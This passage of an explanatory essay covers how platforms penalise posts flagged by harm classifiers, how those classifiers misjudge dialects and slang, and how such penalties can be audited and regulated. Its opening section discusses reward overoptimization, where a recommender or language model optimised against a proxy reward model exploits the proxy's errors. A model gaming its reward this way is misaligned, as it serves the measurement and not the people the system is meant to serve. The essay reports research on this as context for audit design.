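Sarcastic insults earn the highest reward, so the recommender learns to show more of them. Their authors gain readers, other creators copy them, and the supply grows. Sarcastic insults would still earn the most if the penalty weight λ were doubled. Friendly chat would earn more only if λ were above 4. At that weight, a harmless post that the classifier mistakenly scores at 0.2 would lose more than 0.8 points, which is more than any of these posts earns from engagement.

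Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a fixed "gold" model stands in for human judgement, and a proxy model learns from its labels. As the researchers optimised a language model harder against the proxy, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the number of labels. If M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy, and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting behaviour, the improvement grows roughly as

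√min(log M, K)

The formula was proved for a simplified model of choosing among random options. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97–99% of the variation. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra labels help only a little. If data are the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 25%. Optimising further without more labels risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. This is a reason to limit how far training can move a recommender from a trusted earlier version.

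The formula may be too optimistic when applied to a harm penalty. The gold model in these experiments was correct by definition, so more comparisons always brought the proxy closer to the truth. If human raters consistently misread a dialect, more of their ratings would only make the classifier reproduce their error more precisely. Neither study used a feed, so the claim that a recommender would exploit a harm classifier this way is an analogy from proofs and simulations.

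### Language models trained against toxicity classifiers

Evidence from language models comes closer to a real case. In 2021 two teams found that using toxicity classifiers, or their training data, to make models less toxic also made them worse at handling the writing of minority groups.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. When a toxicity classifier steered the model, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on White-aligned English but 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. At the strongest setting of another method, the model's perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, up from about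 three times as high before treatment. Crowdworkers also judged the treated models' continuations of tweets in African American English less relevant and less fluent. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect might have to switch to standard English for such systems to work.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed documents from a model's training data if Perspective scored them above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Human raters agreed that the model's output was less toxic, so the reduction wasn't limited to toxicity that Perspective detects. But the model's ability to predict text fell most for African American English and for passages about women and ethnic minorities.

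After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as likely toxic were false positives. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mostly have suppressed harmless text. Having seen little toxic language, the model was also slightly worse at recognising it. A toxicity detector that Welbl and colleagues built on the filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the ordinary model.

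These models are now outdated, but the tools used to filter and train their successors still have similar biases. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's guardrail, Llama-Guard, also flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

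Classifier errors affect dialects differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models and also found mixed results. All 17 were less accurate on text machine-translated into African American Language, 12 of them significantly, and all gave the translated text lower scores. On pairs of texts written by people, only six scored the mainstream version higher. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from unnatural translations, although the models scored the human-written texts without a prompt, which is not how developers normally use them. None of these later studies measured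 how much ability a current language model loses.

### Random exposure and corrected weights

Training can't correct a model's mistake about a post that has no chance of being shown or labelled. A platform can guarantee that chance by reserving a few places in each feed for posts drawn at random, without applying the penalty. Kalra reports that the Indian platform already mixes in a small share of random posts to learn what people like. In the two-author example, ten random impressions a week would give the penalised author the missing 200 impressions in 20 weeks.

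Showing some posts at random can add little to the hostility readers see. On the invented platform, 5% of all posts are hostile, compared with 3.3% at the top of the penalised feed, so giving 2% of the top places to random posts would raise the hostile share there by about 0.03 percentage points. The platform could still exclude threats and other posts that break its rules.

Random exposure doesn't always slow a feedback loop, because it can help a recommender find the items that hook a reader fastest, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Of the learning systems they simulated, the one that slowed the drift most added a bonus for items it had seldom shown. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of impressions, so the author with 100 impressions would get a bonus 2.2 times as large as the author with 500. They also recommend steadily adding new items so that the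 system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones.

The remedy for labels is to sample posts with known probabilities and weight each label by one divided by the post's probability of being sampled. Suppose moderators on the invented platform check half of the 970 flagged posts and 1% of the other 9,030. On average, they find 200 hostile posts in the first group and one in the second. Without weights, 35% of the labelled posts are hostile. With weights of 2 and 100, the estimate is 200 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 500 hostile posts, or 5% of all posts, which is correct. But a single miss counts for 100 posts, and there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no misses, so the platform needs to check more unflagged posts to learn much from the misses.

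*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a daily version of this, in which posts with more views and higher classifier scores are more likely to be selected, but every post has some chance. This design suits estimating what readers see, but is less suited to finding wrongly demoted posts, which get few views because they were demoted. A platform looking for those posts would also need to sample without regard to views.

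Weights can correct engagement estimates in a similar way. Suppose the penalised author's 100 impressions were so far down the feed that only one person in five looked at them. The system records two engagements and estimates a rate of 4.0%. If it counts only the 20 impressions that people probably saw, the estimate rises to 5.5%, still far below the true 10% because 20 observations are too few to outweigh the average for all authors.

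## How can such a classifier be audited?

An audit of a harm penalty has to test both the classifier's scores and the penalty's effect on the feed, because the damage from errors depends on more than their number. Even a few errors can lose a group many readers if they fall on the group's most popular posts, and many errors do little damage if the penalty weight is small. Outsiders can sometimes test the scores, since they need only access to them and people to label a sample of posts. Testing the effect on the feed requires switching the penalty off, which normally only the platform can do.

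### How many posts to label

The basic test is to draw posts at random, have people label them without seeing the scores, and compare. To estimate a false positive rate f to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

harmless posts. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. The auditor needs roughly that many from every group whose rate the audit reports. On the invented platform, harmless posts by the dialect group make up 9.5% of all posts, so a plain random sample would need about 19,200 posts to contain 1,825 of them. Sampling the group separately takes about a tenth of the labelling.

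A much smaller sample can reveal a large gap. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of one group's harmless posts and 15% of another's, a sample of 300 harmless posts from each group would yield an estimated gap of 10 percentage points, give or take five.

The formula is valid only if errors are independent, but posts by one author share vocabulary, so errors on them can be correlated. If a sample contains five posts per author and the correlation between these errors is 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many posts, or about 3,300. Sampling one post per author avoids the problem.

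Measuring recall takes more labelling because hostile posts are rare. Estimating a recall of 80% to within five points takes 246 hostile posts, which means labelling about 4,900 posts if 5% are hostile. The share can be far lower. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, randomly sampled 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. That is about 87 hateful tweets per language, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about eight points.

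Sampling by score makes better use of the labels. Suppose 90% of posts score below 0.3, 7% score between 0.3 and 0.7, and 3% score higher. An auditor labels 500 posts from each band and finds 5, 100 and 300 hostile ones. In 10,000 posts, those rates would give 90, 140 and 180 hostile posts, so a threshold of 0.7 has an estimated recall of 180 out of 410, or 44%. If the auditor had found ten hostile posts in the lowest band instead of five, the estimate would drop to 36%. Most of the labeling effort should therefore go into low-scoring posts, as with labels for retraining.

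Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any classifier had both high precision and high recall on their random samples. The best conventional classifier for each language put about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average base rate, if a platform demoted that 3.2%, about 4.5% of the demoted tweets would be hateful. GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict instead of a score, reached high recall only with very low precision. Some of the false positives depend on how hate is defined, since 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were abusive or profane without attacking a protected group.

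### Whose labels to use

On the invented platform, the classifier wrongly flags 143 of the dialect group's 950 harmless posts, or 15%. Suppose the auditor hires outsiders who misread the same slang and call 100 of those 143 posts hostile. The auditor would then count 43 false positives among 850 harmless posts. That is 5%, the same rate as for everyone else, so the results would show no gap.

Using labels from people who speak the way the writers do avoids this problem, although these raters will often disagree with one another. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers label each tweet and tried to include speakers of different dialects. They hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if an annotator missed one. The study's first author then reviewed every tweet that anyone had called hateful. This review makes the labels more consistent but gives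 extra weight to one person's reading.

The auditor also has to know which group each post's writer belongs to. Writers can report this themselves, or a program can look for features of a dialect, as Dorn's team did with tweets from Los Angeles. Mistakes at this step usually shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose the false positive rate is 15% for the dialect group and 5% for everyone else. If a fifth of the posts attributed to the dialect group are really by other people, the group's measured rate is 13%.

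### Calibration by group

If the platform subtracts λp, the auditor should also check calibration within each group. Suppose that among posts scored 0.7, only 40% of those by the dialect group are hostile, compared with 70% of those by other writers. At λ = 0.5, a dialect-group post with that score loses 0.35 points, when it would lose 0.20 if the score were calibrated. On the invented platform, the extra 0.15 points lower the post by 1,500 places.

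A well-calibrated classifier can still have different error rates for different groups. In the next example, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of hostility in both groups, and a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scored 0.7 | 50, of which 15 harmless | 200, of which 60 harmless |
| Posts scored 0.1 | 950, of which 855 harmless | 800, of which 720 harmless |
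| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 15 of 870 (1.7%) | 60 of 780 (7.7%) |

Group B has more hostile posts, so more of its harmless posts also land in the high band. When base rates differ, no adjustment can equalise both calibration and error rates, except in special cases such as a perfect classifier. An auditor should therefore report both, but the penalty determines which deserves more weight. Calibration matters more if the platform subtracts λp, and false positives matter more if it demotes everything above a threshold.

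### From a count of flags to a count of hostile posts

Once an audit has measured the recall R and the false positive rate f, the auditor can use them to estimate what share of posts is hostile from the share q that the classifier flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, is

π = (q − f) / (R − f)

On the invented platform, q is 9.7%, f is 6% and R is 80%, so π = 3.7 / 74 = 5%, which is the true share. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of f and R.

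| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated share of hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 7% | 80% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 80% | −0.4% |
| 6% | 70% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 90% | 4.4% |

A one-point mistake in the false positive rate distorts the estimated share of hostile posts more than a ten-point mistake in recall, because 95% of the posts are harmless. To keep this source of error below half a percentage point, the auditor would have to label about 14,300 harmless posts. Labelling 7,300 random posts and counting the hostile ones would give the same precision without a classifier. Correcting for the classifier's errors saves work only if the auditor can reuse the same error rates for many days or experiments.

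Reusing old error rates is risky. In the earlier example, a launch doubled the dialect group's share of harmless posts, and flags rose from 9.7% to 10.65% although hostility stayed at 5%. Correcting the new flag rate with the old false positive rate gives estimated hostility of (10.65 − 6) / 74, or 6.3%, so the launch still appears to have increased hostility. Correcting each group's flags with that group's own error rates would remove the mistake.

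### Changing one term

Another test uses pairs of texts that differ only in one word or phrase. An auditor might submit "I'm about to leave" and "I'm finna leave", which mean the same thing, and find scores of 0.03 and 0.07. At λ = 0.5, the dialect word lowers the post by 0.02 points, or 200 places on the invented platform. This test needs few examples because the rest of the sentence is the same in both texts. If the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 pairs give the average difference to within 0.02.

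*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same approach for words that name a group. It puts the names of seven groups into the same sentence templates, giving 421 test cases per group. A language model that the researchers had trained on labelled tweets correctly classified only 35% of the cases about women, compared with 69–74% for each of the other groups. Perspective scored about 80% for every group. These cases are all texts about a group, so a classifier can pass the test while misreading texts by the group's members.

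Swapping words can also make a sentence unnatural, or change its meaning in ways the auditor doesn't notice. Mire's reward models, for example, showed a much clearer bias on machine-translated dialect than on texts written by people. Pairs work best if speakers of the dialect write or check them.

### HateCheck

HateCheck is a set of functional tests, an approach borrowed from software engineering in which each test checks one ability. Röttger and colleagues chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote an insult in order to object to it. The team collected 59 candidate abilities and kept 29, leaving out those for which people disagree about the right answer, such as judging humour.

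Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "No Muslim deserves to die." Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If more than one disagreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences. The table gives the share that each system judged correctly, for three of the four systems tested.

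| Test | Right answer | BERT trained on tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 48% | 68% | 16% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 13% | 4% | 96% |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | Harmless | 27% | 16% | 80% |
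| All hateful sentences | Hateful | 76% | 90% | 9% |
| All harmless sentences | Harmless | 36% | 48% | 87% |

SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, missed 91% of the hateful sentences. It passed most of the harmless tests because it flagged very little. Perspective had the opposite weakness and flagged 96% of the sentences that rejected a hateful statement by negating it.

The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so Perspective's failure on 52% of them doesn't mean it would flag half of all harmless posts in a feed. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They suggest that developers train on new sentences similar to those a model failed. HateCheck's own sentences have been public for six years, and if a developer has trained on them, a high score may reflect memorization.

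### Later suites, and tests for slang

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages but dropped the test for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. All four systems originally tested with HateCheck had failed that test. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) also omits it. That suite adapted the templates to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using language models to draft the translations and native speakers to correct them.

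OpenAI's o3 did best on the Southeast Asian tests, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. In the detailed results, models without extra training still did worst on text that quotes or cites hate to condemn it, although the abstract calls slang the hardest category. They also often misjudged negated hate. The suite doesn't test sentences that mix languages, even though these are common online in the region.

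Ng and colleagues also showed why a platform should rerun a test suite after each retraining. Training Google's Gemma on labelled social media posts raised its F1 by 11.7 points on Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and lowered it by 12.0 points on Mandarin. An average over languages would have hidden both changes.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) provides a dataset suited to measuring false positives on slang. It contains 3,405 examples of more than 500 queer slang terms, taken from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. Every example is harmless, so any flag is an error. Hate speech detectors gave higher toxicity scores to terms from African-American and Latine communities. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the examples, an auditor using the whole set can measure that rate to within 0.7 percentage points. But the examples cover more than 20 communities,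 and the margin for a community with 170 examples would be over three percentage points.

The way the sentences were selected may also make classifiers look better than they are. Veloso and colleagues began with almost 198,000 sentences and had GPT-5 Mini pick out those that used a term in its queer sense. Human annotators never saw the uses that the model missed, which other classifiers may also find difficult. Thirty-three volunteers then checked about an eighth of the data.

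The nearest equivalent for young people's speech is the dataset from Li and colleagues, which includes 1,794 messages that participants had received. An auditor can use it to test whether a classifier detects what hurts young people, but not to isolate the effect of one slang word, because it isn't built from matched pairs.

Test suites also let outsiders compare commercial systems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed hate speech in coded language. This kind of audit is possible because anyone can send text to these services, but a platform's own ranking classifier usually has no public access point.

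Audits of the same tool may not be comparable because they can use different thresholds. Röttger and colleagues counted a sentence as flagged if Perspective's identity-attack score was at least 0.5, while Chance and Chang used 0.7. An audit of a feed should use the platform's own threshold, or the raw scores if the platform subtracts them from a post's ranking score.

Asking a language model to explain its verdicts is a poor substitute for testing the model. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory speech to their prompts, the models repeated the wording in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Different models gave very similar explanations even when their verdicts differed.

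### Weighting mistakes by lost readers

Testing the penalty starts with a different count. Suppose one version of a classifier wrongly demotes 100 posts that would each have had 10 views, and another wrongly demotes 20 posts that would each have had 1,000. If each demoted post loses all its views, the first version makes five times as many mistakes, but the second costs authors 20,000 views instead of 1,000. An exposure-weighted measure adds up the loss:

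L = Σ(v₀ − v₁)

The sum runs over harmless posts, v₀ is the number of views a post would get without the penalty, and v₁ is the number it gets with the penalty. Dividing L by the sum of v₀ gives the share of harmless posts' views that the penalty removes, and the auditor can calculate this share for each group.

The same subtraction measures the benefit when the posts are harmful. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) proposes "prevented dissemination" as a measure of what moderation achieves. If a platform removes a post after most of its readers have seen it, the removal prevents little dissemination, even though it counts as a success in a tally of decisions.

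Total views can hide what happens to small accounts. An author who usually has 40 readers and loses 30 adds the same amount to L as a celebrity who loses 30 out of a million. The audit should also report the share of readers each author loses, and how that share varies within a group.

The platform can record v₁ but has to estimate v₀. One method is to replay stored feed requests with λ = 0, note where each post would have ranked, and assign it the usual number of views for that position. This misses later effects, such as the reposts a post would have received if more people had seen it. It also requires the platform to keep the candidate posts and their scores. Facebook once had an internal tool that helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did. In one of the documents Cameron and colleagues released, an employee laments the loss of this tool.

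### Switching the penalty off

An experiment measures the later effects that a replay misses. The platform turns off the penalty for a random group of users, called a holdout, and compares their feeds with everyone else's. Such tests are worth running for a long time because the effects can reverse. In Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms, described earlier, users were more active after a month but less active after two years, which an ordinary launch test would have missed.

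An audit of one classifier needs a holdout in which only that classifier's penalty is switched off, whereas Facebook switched off several terms together. The audit should also report results for separate groups of users because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

To measure what authors lose to the penalty, the platform has to choose authors at random and exempt their posts in every feed. A holdout of readers, like the browser experiments, shows almost nothing about that loss. On the invented platform, 10% of the dialect group's harmless posts would reach the top if their authors were exempt, compared with 8.5% under the penalty. A test with about 5,800 such posts on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would slightly overestimate what authors would gain if the platform removed the penalty for everyone,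 because the exempt posts would compete against posts that still carry it.

Facebook staff studied the effects of demotions. Besides the note on "collateral damage" to viewers' feeds, the documents that Cameron and colleagues list include an internal audit of the company's demotion work and a 2020 explainer on newer ways to measure whether demotions were effective. An auditor could measure the damage to viewers by showing them a sample of demoted posts and asking which they would have wanted to see. Such a survey would barely register the loss of a joke that only the author's 30 friends would enjoy, unless it included those friends.

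Surveys can also track the penalty's benefit. In Meta's TRIPS survey, users of Facebook and Instagram reported whether they had experienced bullying, nudity and other problems in the past seven days. Comparing answers from users inside and outside a holdout would test the penalty without relying on the classifier that sets it.

### Testing a feed from outside

Outside researchers can run their own version of the experiment with a browser extension, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues did in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). An extension can also record which posts a volunteer sees and in what order. It works on the feeds of real users with real histories, but it captures only what the platform sends to the browser, so it can't record posts that the penalty has pushed out of the feed altogether.

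Test accounts give the auditor more control. A researcher can set up accounts that follow the same people, publish two versions of a harmless message from matched authors, and record where each version appears in the accounts' feeds. Randomly assigning the versions to the authors keeps reputation from distorting the result. But new accounts have no friends or past activity, so a feed that depends on predicted replies may treat them differently from established accounts. Platforms may also detect and close them.

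If a penalty has a public trigger, outsiders can check whether engagement drops after it. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* did this for Facebook's policy of demoting repeat sources of misinformation, and found that engagement per post fell significantly after fact-checkers had marked two or more of a source's links as false. A toxicity score applies from the moment of posting, so outsiders have no trigger date around which to compare engagement.

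Tonneau and colleagues tested indirectly whether Twitter consistently demoted violent hate speech. If it had, those tweets should have drawn less engagement than comparable ones. They drew slightly more in the first ten minutes, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the penalty was absent, because shocking tweets may attract enough reactions to hide a demotion. The researchers had no view counts, which would have allowed a more direct test.

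### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders the strongest legal claim to this information. Platforms must publish regular reports on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language. This breakdown can show that a classifier works poorly in Maltese, but not that it works poorly on a dialect of English or on teenagers' slang.

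Whether the duty covers demotion depends on why the platform demotes a post. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, argued that platforms benefit from leaving reduction "in the shadow of removal policies", and that the definition of content moderation should include both reduction and removal. The Act's definition includes demotion when it targets illegal content or content that breaks the platform's terms, and the platform must then also give the author a reason. But a platform could argue that a λp term applied to every lawful post is part of its recommender's design rather than content moderation. The Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders, but this requirement doesn't cover error rates.

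The Act also doesn't fix a formula for the error rate. The invented platform's classifier flags 970 posts, 570 of them wrongly, and misses 100 hostile ones. Its owner could publish any of these figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all posts | 9,330 of 10,000 | 93.3% |
| Share of harmless posts flagged | 570 of 9,500 | 6.0% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 570 of 970 | 58.8% |
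| Share of flags overturned on appeal, if 5% of wrongly flagged authors appeal and win | about 29 of 970 | 2.9% |

A report that gives only one "error rate" needs to define it before readers can use it to judge a penalty. If 5% of posts should be flagged, a classifier that flags none has an accuracy of 95%. An error rate based on appeals is especially misleading for demotions, because authors seldom know about them and so seldom appeal.

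Some published figures concern moderation staffing. X reported its number of moderators by language for August to October 2023, and later reported that 31% of its manual moderation decisions in 2024 were about hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues used these figures to simulate a system in which a classifier ranked tweets and three moderators reviewed each of the highest-ranked ones. With that staffing, review would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. The figures cover only human review, so an auditor can't use them to find out how many harmless posts X's ranking demoted.

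Similarly, counts of enforcement decisions reveal neither recall nor the false positive rate, because they have no denominator. In its last transparency report before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories on which it acted most, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months later.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors judge whether the platform complies with the law, a narrower question than how its classifier treats particular groups. They can confirm that the platform published an error rate without themselves checking whether that rate holds for dialect or slang.

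Data access could let outsiders run those tests. Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU can apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. To test a harm penalty, they would need a random sample of posts, including posts that almost nobody saw, with each post's text, classifier scores, views, and rank with and without the penalty. They would still have to find out which writers belong to which group.

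In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for breaching transparency duties that included giving researchers access to public data. Tonneau and colleagues could collect a full day of tweets because Twitter still offered researchers broad access in 2022, and they warn that such access continues to shrink.

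## Should platforms penalise less, penalise differently or reward something else?

A platform that finds many wrongful demotions can weaken the penalty, redesign it, or order the feed by something other than a harm score. Meta weakened its penalties in January 2025.

### Meta's case for penalising less

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the change in a post called "More speech, fewer mistakes". Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes him as writing that Meta demoted "too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards". Meta was removing most of these demotions and would apply the rest only when it was more confident that a post broke a rule. In the terms used here, Meta set d = 1 for most of these classifiers and raised the threshold t for the others.

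Meta also changed its approach to removing posts. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, the plan was to limit automated flagging to the most severe violations, wait for users to report the others, and require several human reviewers to agree before removing a post. FIRE supports the plan because it expects any automated system to produce false positives.

Meta has some evidence for its case. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta then switched off the automated systems that made too many errors, raised thresholds and added reviews. It says the number of mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025.

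These errors had harmed groups that Meta's rules were meant to protect. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission and noted reports that the mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that Jewish users had complained to him about losing posts opposing antisemitism. HateCheck found the same weakness in classifiers.

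All of these figures concern removals. Meta's demotions covered posts that were more doubtful, and were probably wrong more often. A higher error rate would strengthen the case for dropping demotions, but Meta has given no error rate for them.

The removal figures also suggest that Meta gave up many correct decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, the commission heard that Facebook acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Asked for a plausible explanation of the drop, Good said he didn't know. If 20% of the earlier decisions were mistakes, about 1.2 million were wrong, but the total fell by 4.6 million, so Meta would have stopped making about three correct decisions for every mistake it avoided. The drop could consist entirely of mistakes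 only if at least 79% of the earlier decisions were wrong. The true ratio is uncertain because 20% is the top of a range of error rates for all kinds of removal, and because Meta also relaxed its hate-speech rules, so some of those posts no longer break them.

### Did hateful comments quadruple?

The best-known evidence against Meta's decision is *Safety Off*, a June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. CCDH researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments on posts by 100 members of the House of Representatives. According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, the members were the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats with the most followers, and the comments came from the six months before and the six months after the change.

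Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that CCDH produced the count using two language models as classifiers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and that manual checks put their accuracy at about 79%. It also reports that the total number of comments in the sample rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the rates rose much less than the counts.

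| Kind of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

If the share of comments that were hateful had stayed the same, the growth in comments would have raised the number of hateful ones from 6,900 to about 17,600. That share rose by about 70%, while the share that were harassment did not rise. The share is more useful for judging moderation, but the fourfold rise in the number of hateful comments, to 30,000, may matter more to a politician reading them, because extra harmless comments don't make the hateful ones easier to read.

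If the 79% is precision, the false positive rate would have had to more than quadruple for classifier errors to explain the whole rise in the share. The 79% is unlikely to be accuracy over all comments, because 21% of 7.8 million would be 1.6 million errors, and the models flagged only about 100,000 comments. If 21% of the hateful comments flagged in the first period were false positives, the models wrongly flagged about 7 in every 10,000 comments as hateful. At the same rate, the second period would contain about 3,700 false positives, and genuine hateful comments would have risen from about 5,500 to 26,300, or nearly fivefold.

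A change that large is unlikely but possible if people began to argue about different subjects. *Evaluation in Online Safety*, by the British regulator Ofcom, recommends checking whether a classifier's errors are random or systematic before trusting a trend measured with it. Here, that would mean labelling a random sample of comments from each period separately.

The choice of model also matters. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a test on 1.3 million generated sentences, some of which used slurs in praise, such as "All [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation model still treated the slurs as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

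CCDH applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so the rule change can't have inflated the later count. If anything, the count leaves out abuse that the old rules banned and the new ones allow. Meta replied that its reports show no increase in the prevalence of hateful conduct during 2025. The two claims can both be true, because prevalence is a share of what people view across the whole platform, while CCDH studied the comments under 100 politicians' posts. Meta's measure could also stay level because fewer posts count as hateful under the narrower rule.

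The cause of the rise is unclear. Meta began to recommend more political content at about the same time that it cut removals and demotions, the second period coincided with a new presidency, and CCDH had no comparison group. In the month of the announcement, Iyer (2025) predicted in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* that the changes to the algorithm would probably matter most. The jump from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments fits that prediction. Weaker moderation may explain part of the rise in the hateful share, but the count can't separate the effect of cutting demotions from that of cutting removals.

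Ynetnews, citing Meta's transparency reports, says automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million over the same periods. The figure for user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, too little to make up the difference. If mistakes and removals both fell by half, the share of removals that were mistaken stayed about the same. This comparison is rough because the two declines cover different periods and may not cover the same countries, but it raises the possibility that Meta mostly made fewer decisions rather than better ones.

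The Anti-Defamation League also relied on classifiers, its own and Perspective, to study 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) instead uses a survey of about 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people. According to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*, 66% said they had witnessed harmful content and more than 90% said they felt less protected from it. But the survey has no comparable figures from before the policy change, and people who felt strongly about the change may have been more likely to answer.

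### What a confidence threshold assumes

Meta's dispute with its critics is partly about how bad each kind of error is. Let a be the cost of demoting a harmless post and b the cost of leaving a hostile one in place. If a calibrated classifier returns p, demoting the post has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and leaving it has an expected cost of pb. Demotion is the better choice when

p > a / (a + b)

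A platform that sets its threshold at 0.5 treats a wrongful demotion and a miss as equally bad. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, it treats a wrongful demotion as nine times as bad as a miss. That change is a moral judgement, even if the platform describes it as a technical improvement. The harm from errors also varies. Missing a threat is worse than missing an insult, for example, so one threshold can't suit both.

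### Capping and discounting the penalty

A platform can keep the penalty but limit the damage that any mistake does. If it runs several classifiers, it can cap their combined effect at c:

S = E − min(λ(p₁ + p₂ + p₃), c)

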